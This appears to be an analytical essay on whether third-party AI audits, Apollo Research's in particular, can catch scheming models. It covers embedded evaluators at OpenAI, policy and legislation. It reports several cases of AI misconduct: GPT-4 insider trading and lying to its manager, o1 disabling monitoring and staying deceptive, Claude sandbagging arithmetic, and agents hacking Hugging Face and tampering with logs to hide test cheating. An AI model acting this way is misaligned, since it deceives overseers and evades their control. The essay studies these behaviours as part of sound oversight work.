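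Developers have made interpretability useful for some audits. Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned being tested less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if suspicion had been making it behave better. Similar experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also increased misaligned behaviour somewhat. Such tools can correct for part of what a behavioural test misses, but they do not yet explain a model's behaviour well enough to guarantee that it is safe. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

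Apollo's argument also depended on developers not training against the audits. A developer can do this without intending to cheat. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how a developer responds when something goes wrong during training. It may go back to an earlier version and fix the faulty reward, or add new data to overwrite the bad behaviour. Each fix can be reasonable, but after enough rounds the developer has selected a model that no longer triggers its warnings, and that model may not be safe. If the developer keeps replacing alarming reasoning with nicer-looking examples, the effect becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning.

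The most serious difficulty for the many-shot argument is that the repeated attempts Apollo wanted create pressure to pass the audit. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable.

Finally, the 2023 post assumed that developers could build a system safely before auditing it. The risk Apollo had in mind was a model copying itself out of the company's computers during training. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a different failure, but it undermines the same assumption, because OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company well before anyone would have tested the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concluded that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem.

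OpenAI afterwards promised to improve its training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. On the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed those steps in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, but complained that OpenAI's report contained little about the company's decision-making and safety culture. An auditor who sees only the finished model cannot examine either of these.

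### Looking inside the model and its training

Apollo has responded by asking for much more access than behavioural evaluations require. In May 2026 it argued that evaluators should assume every model is aware of being tested and that this affects the results. To counter this effect, evaluators need white-box access, which covers a model's internals as well as its outputs.

Apollo wanted evaluators to see a model's raw reasoning and internal activity, and to be able to train it further. Evaluators should also get versions with fewer safety restrictions, because safety training may suppress a dangerous tendency without removing it. If a developer can reduce a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. The editing experiment on o3 would have been impossible with ordinary access.

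White-box access to a finished model may still come too late. Apollo argued in July that a scheming model can escape detection if it meets two conditions. It chooses well when to misbehave, so that it does nothing visibly wrong while its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A model might meet both by the end of training but not in the middle, when its scheming could still be easy to see. Apollo therefore proposed assessments of the whole training run, with increasing access:

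- Evaluators test intermediate versions of the model, looking for tendencies that appear and then vanish from view.
- They inspect the training data and the model's attempts at training tasks, to check whether training actually rewarded scheming.
- They review a record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded, which would expose the repeated fixing described above.

The second kind of inspection could also help developers fix a model. If the model learned to scheme from one faulty dataset, the developer can remove that dataset. If the tendency came from a general pressure across hundreds of training tasks, there may be no simple fix. Apollo worried that developers would too readily conclude that a problem was easy to fix.

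The proposal is more convincing as a way to look for scheming than as a way to rule it out. Apollo said it was very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training. It also conceded that nobody had yet seen a full schemer emerge in practice, so it was unclear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo planned to conduct these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard.

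### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators access to a model's internals. Someone with a copy of the weights could publish them or use the model for harm, and a competitor would benefit greatly from knowing how the developer trained it. Apollo Research accepts that these concerns are serious, but argues that evaluators could analyze a model's internals without being able to copy the weights.

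Different kinds of information need different protection. Training data and reasoning transcripts are valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep them on its own computers and limit how much leaves. An algorithmic trick may take only a sentence to explain, and network controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering it. For such secrets, Apollo mainly proposes a non-disclosure agreement, citing the precedent of financial auditors and chip manufacturers that handle rival clients' secrets. It also suggests starting with old training runs, where a leak would do less harm, or having the developer run the evaluator's automated checks and return only the scores. The last option protects secrets best, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the checks honestly and has little room to investigate unexpected results.

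Placing evaluators inside the company could ease part of this conflict. The research organisation GovAI argues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this arrangement would allow deeper access under stronger security controls. An embedded evaluator can work on the developer's own systems, question its staff and examine how it uses models internally. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

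### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. The signatories asked that evaluators have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, protection from retaliation, and direct communication with the board. Under the letter's terms, companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as security and customers' privacy. Apollo Research welcomed the promises in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

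*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) also sets a demanding standard for what evaluators should check. A developer must be able to claim with confidence that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect any reasoning about it. Most of these claims are that something is absent, which behavioural tests could not establish in 2023. Embedded evaluators would have more places to look, but the first three claims still depend heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion is much weaker evidence if a model can hide its reasoning.

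OpenAI agreed to a trial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six of its staff would work inside the company for four months and examine all four claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also named METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors, and said OpenAI would provide a secure environment on its premises.

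The terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), give Apollo considerable freedom to criticise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but thought the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge.

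Within three weeks, Apollo publicly complained about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo could not properly examine what models do during internal use, where the Hugging Face break-in suggests some of the most urgent risks lie. Transluce also said its own pilot had not offered employee-like access.

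## Do governments and the public act on what auditors find?

When Apollo thought that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, it could complain in public but could not force OpenAI to give it more access. The 2023 post describes two ways audits might bring outside pressure on developers. Evidence of misalignment could persuade officials and the public to support regulation. The fact that AI is audited at all would also signal that the technology is potentially dangerous.

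Evidence meant to lead to regulation has to convince non-specialists. Apollo Research gave the examples of evaluations showing that a model has superhuman hacking ability or can manipulate its users to get money. Officials might respond by requiring safety measures or slowing AI progress in general. Auditors could advise them from a more neutral position than developers can.

People can take an audit as a warning or as a reassurance. Apollo also hoped that effective audits would increase public trust, attract investment and spread the use of AI, partly by preventing accidents like those that damaged confidence in nuclear power. In September 2026, when six companies promised to hire auditors, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'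 safety commitments*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke after the same meeting of "very real risks".

*Announcing Apollo Research* set the more ambitious aim of shifting the burden of proof. In 2023, people who worried about AI had to show that a model was dangerous. Apollo hoped that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would lead to developers having to show that their models were safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do.

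Under that announcement, Akash asked what happens after a test for a dangerous ability "goes off". A reply pointed to forthcoming work by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Their *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer whose model fails a set of evaluations should pause some of its research. Other developers would hear of the discovery and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or the law.

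Another commenter doubted that a positive result from a deception test could be both convincing and early enough to act on. Apollo's best-known demonstrations left plenty of time to act, but Apollo had to stage them.

### Two demonstrations

For the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo built a simulation in which GPT-4 traded shares for an invented company. Messages told the model the company was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then gave it a tip about a coming merger, although its manager had made clear that the company disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs. When it did, it hid the real reason from its manager about 90% of the time, and usually kept lying when the manager asked directly. Nobody had told it to use the tip or to lie. GPT-4 made the trade much less often when Apollo reduced the pressure or explicitly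 forbade insider trading.

The BBC and Bloomberg mentioned the demonstration, according to Apollo Research, as did the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in a statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. Evidence that it affected policy is harder to find. The British government had announced its AI Safety Institute about a week before the summit, so the public showing cannot have prompted that decision. At most, it gave officials a vivid example of a risk they had already decided to study.

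In December 2024 Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which put six models through six kinds of test. Most tests gave the model a goal and then let it read files that contained a reason to act against its developers. In one, the model learned that a monitoring system would prevent it from achieving its goal and that it could switch the system off. In another, it learned that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored high in arithmetic.

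Five of the six models schemed in at least one test. OpenAI's o1 switched off the monitoring in about 5% of runs, and after scheming it remained deceptive in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 99% to 34% when a high score would make it lose its arithmetic ability. OpenAI published the o1 results in the model's system card, and outlets including *Time* covered the study.

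One objection is that Apollo contrived these situations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such findings are easy to misread. In these tests, researchers give a model a goal and sensitive information, then add conflicting instructions, threats of shutdown or chances to evade oversight. Some of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The 5% rate under that instruction is almost no guide to how often o1 would disable monitoring in ordinary use.

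The objection applies to claims about how likely models are to scheme, but not to the claim in the study's title. Apollo Research still describes the result as showing that models were capable of scheming in controlled settings, and a staged test can establish that. The objection is also weaker for the arithmetic test, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even when its instructions gave it no goal to protect.

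Lawmakers responded more strongly to a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to, and the break-in dominated a Senate hearing that September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the senators much of the detail. About 1,200 of some 10,000 agents had joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

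METR's evidence reached lawmakers only after the harm had occurred. This supports a weaker version of Apollo's theory, in which auditors explain an accident to officials who are already alarmed. Apollo had hoped that an audit could alarm officials before an accident happened.

### False confidence

Apollo Research conceded in the 2023 post that audits might do more harm than good by creating false confidence. An auditor could overestimate how much a test shows, or a developer could use an audit to look safer than it is, which Apollo called safety-washing. Apollo believed careful communication and better methods would minimise these risks, and that licensing might stop lax auditors from giving undeserved approval.

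Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* suggests that careful wording would not be enough. A reassuring evaluation depends on the assumptions that the testers have thought of every serious way the model could cause harm, that their test tasks are good substitutes for the real ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full abilities. They argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to halt development when a test shows unacceptable danger or when the developer cannot adequately justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result.

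This rule would put the burden of proof where Apollo wanted it. But if Barnett and Thiergart are right about the state of the science, it could now stop much of the work at leading developers, and few governments would accept that because of an argument about test validity.

*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, compared audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, consultancies and civil society groups, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The outcome depended on the institutions around an audit as well as on its design and methods, so even a technically excellent audit can fail to change anything if nobody with power has to respond to it.

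This criticism is serious for Apollo because it concerns what happened after real audits. Much of the earlier auditing dealt with harms such as discrimination, and governments may take the risk of catastrophe more seriously. But auditors of the most advanced models depend more on the developer's permission, whereas a journalist can often test a public product without asking.

Apollo Research gave a partial reply in *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024), which states that evaluations alone cannot assure safety and calls for a code of conduct, eventual certification of evaluators, and mechanisms to "evaluate the evaluators". It also proposes linking evaluation results to databases of later incidents. Governments could then see which tests had missed a danger and stop relying on those tests or on the evaluators who ran them.

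Linking results to incidents is a good answer to false confidence, because outsiders could then check auditors' track records. But for the rare catastrophes that most concern Apollo, those records would come too late. They also do little to answer Birhane and colleagues, since even a certified auditor with an excellent record cannot make a developer act. Apollo accepted this in 2023, when it argued that regulators should eventually be able to enforce safety standards based on auditors' recommendations.

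In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose another remedy for false confidence, a set of four assurance levels that range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. METR's lightweight October 2026 review of Anthropic and Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI both count as audits under Apollo's definition. If each came with a stated level, the public would know how much confidence it deserves, and developers would find it harder to pass off a light review as a thorough one.

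### What the rules require

"Theories of Change for AI Auditing" assumes that the law will require external audits and action on bad results. By December 2026, these assumptions were partly true in the European Union, but neither was true in the United States.

| Rules | Outside assessment of models | Who chooses the assessor | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Expected of companies that sign the code, with exceptions | The developer, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
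| California's SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose it | The developer | None specified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Optional | The developer | None specified |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | The government | No licensing requirement |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise to hire an auditor | The developer | None specified |

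The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless a model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search and find no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. Signatories also promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable by their own definition.

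The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. It can send in its own experts and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is close to the authority Apollo wanted regulators to have. However, no particular test result obliges the Commission to act.

Two American state legislatures passed bills that came close to meeting both of Apollo's assumptions, but neither bill became law as passed. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and made the text similar to California's newer law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

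That newer law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which lets the state act against the crudest safety-washing. Developers must report certain incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. But the definition excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so Apollo's findings on the early Claude Opus 4 would not have counted.

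At the federal level, the June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. *Lawfare* argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a model without an audit law. But the order does not give auditors the authority Apollo had in mind, because it sets no rule tying an auditor's finding to a government decision.

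OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord of 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. It covers internal controls, staff with the power to oversee models, external assessment and review by an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

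Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of that month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

The accord lets each company choose its own auditor, which Apollo Research warned against in 2023, and nobody can penalise a company for choosing a lenient one. It is too early to tell whether the companies will choose lenient auditors. Several had already brought in critical evaluators voluntarily.

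### Models that anyone can download

Even a strict audit law might not cover every developer. Apollo assumed that a handful of organisations would control the most powerful systems, and thought auditing would be much harder, though not impossible, if everyone could train or strongly modify such systems.

The assumption still holds for the strongest models, but only for some months at a time, because the best downloadable models are about that far behind. Most of these come from Chinese companies, none of which signed the White House accord. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and connect it to new tools, and nobody can recall the copies. An audit has to happen before publication to prevent harm, since a later one can only warn people about it.

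Audits of the leading models remain useful as early warnings. If an auditor finds that a closed model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, defenders may have a few months to prepare before a downloadable model can do the same. Findings about scheming are less likely to apply to other models, because a tendency to scheme can depend on how a particular developer trained its model. Apollo said that preventing a catastrophe in such a world would probably require very strong regulatory backing, and a voluntary agreement among six American companies provides far less.

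### Hobbhahn's testimony

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told a Senate subcommittee that models were already scheming and that their abilities were improving faster than the tools for monitoring and controlling them. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, according to Liu. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution, and that training other models to interpret such reasoning would be very brittle.

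LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn asked Congress to consider requiring embedded evaluations. Other recommendations included better monitoring and control, and keeping models' reasoning readable. A law requiring embedded evaluations would fulfil Apollo's assumption about mandatory audits.

The senators were more interested in liability. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, and Senator Chris Murphy announced plans for a bill to impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents carry out hacks. The penalties could encourage developers to pay for rigorous audits, but the bill would punish harm after it happened rather than require anyone to act on a warning. Other senators worried that strict rules would let China take the lead.

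The testimony also bears on a promise Apollo made at its launch. *Announcing Apollo Research* said that if Apollo's best tools proved insufficient for auditing potentially dangerous models, the organisation would make the inadequacy of current evaluations widely known and argue for preventing such models from being developed and deployed.

Hobbhahn kept the promise to publicise the problem, in about as prominent a place as an auditor could find. It is less clear that he kept the promise to argue for prevention, because none of the recommendations that Liu and LaCasse reported would stop a developer from building or releasing a model that auditors cannot properly assess. Yet the promise covered "potentially dangerous models", and Hobbhahn told the senators that the recent incidents were "warning shots" and that "next time, we may not be so lucky."
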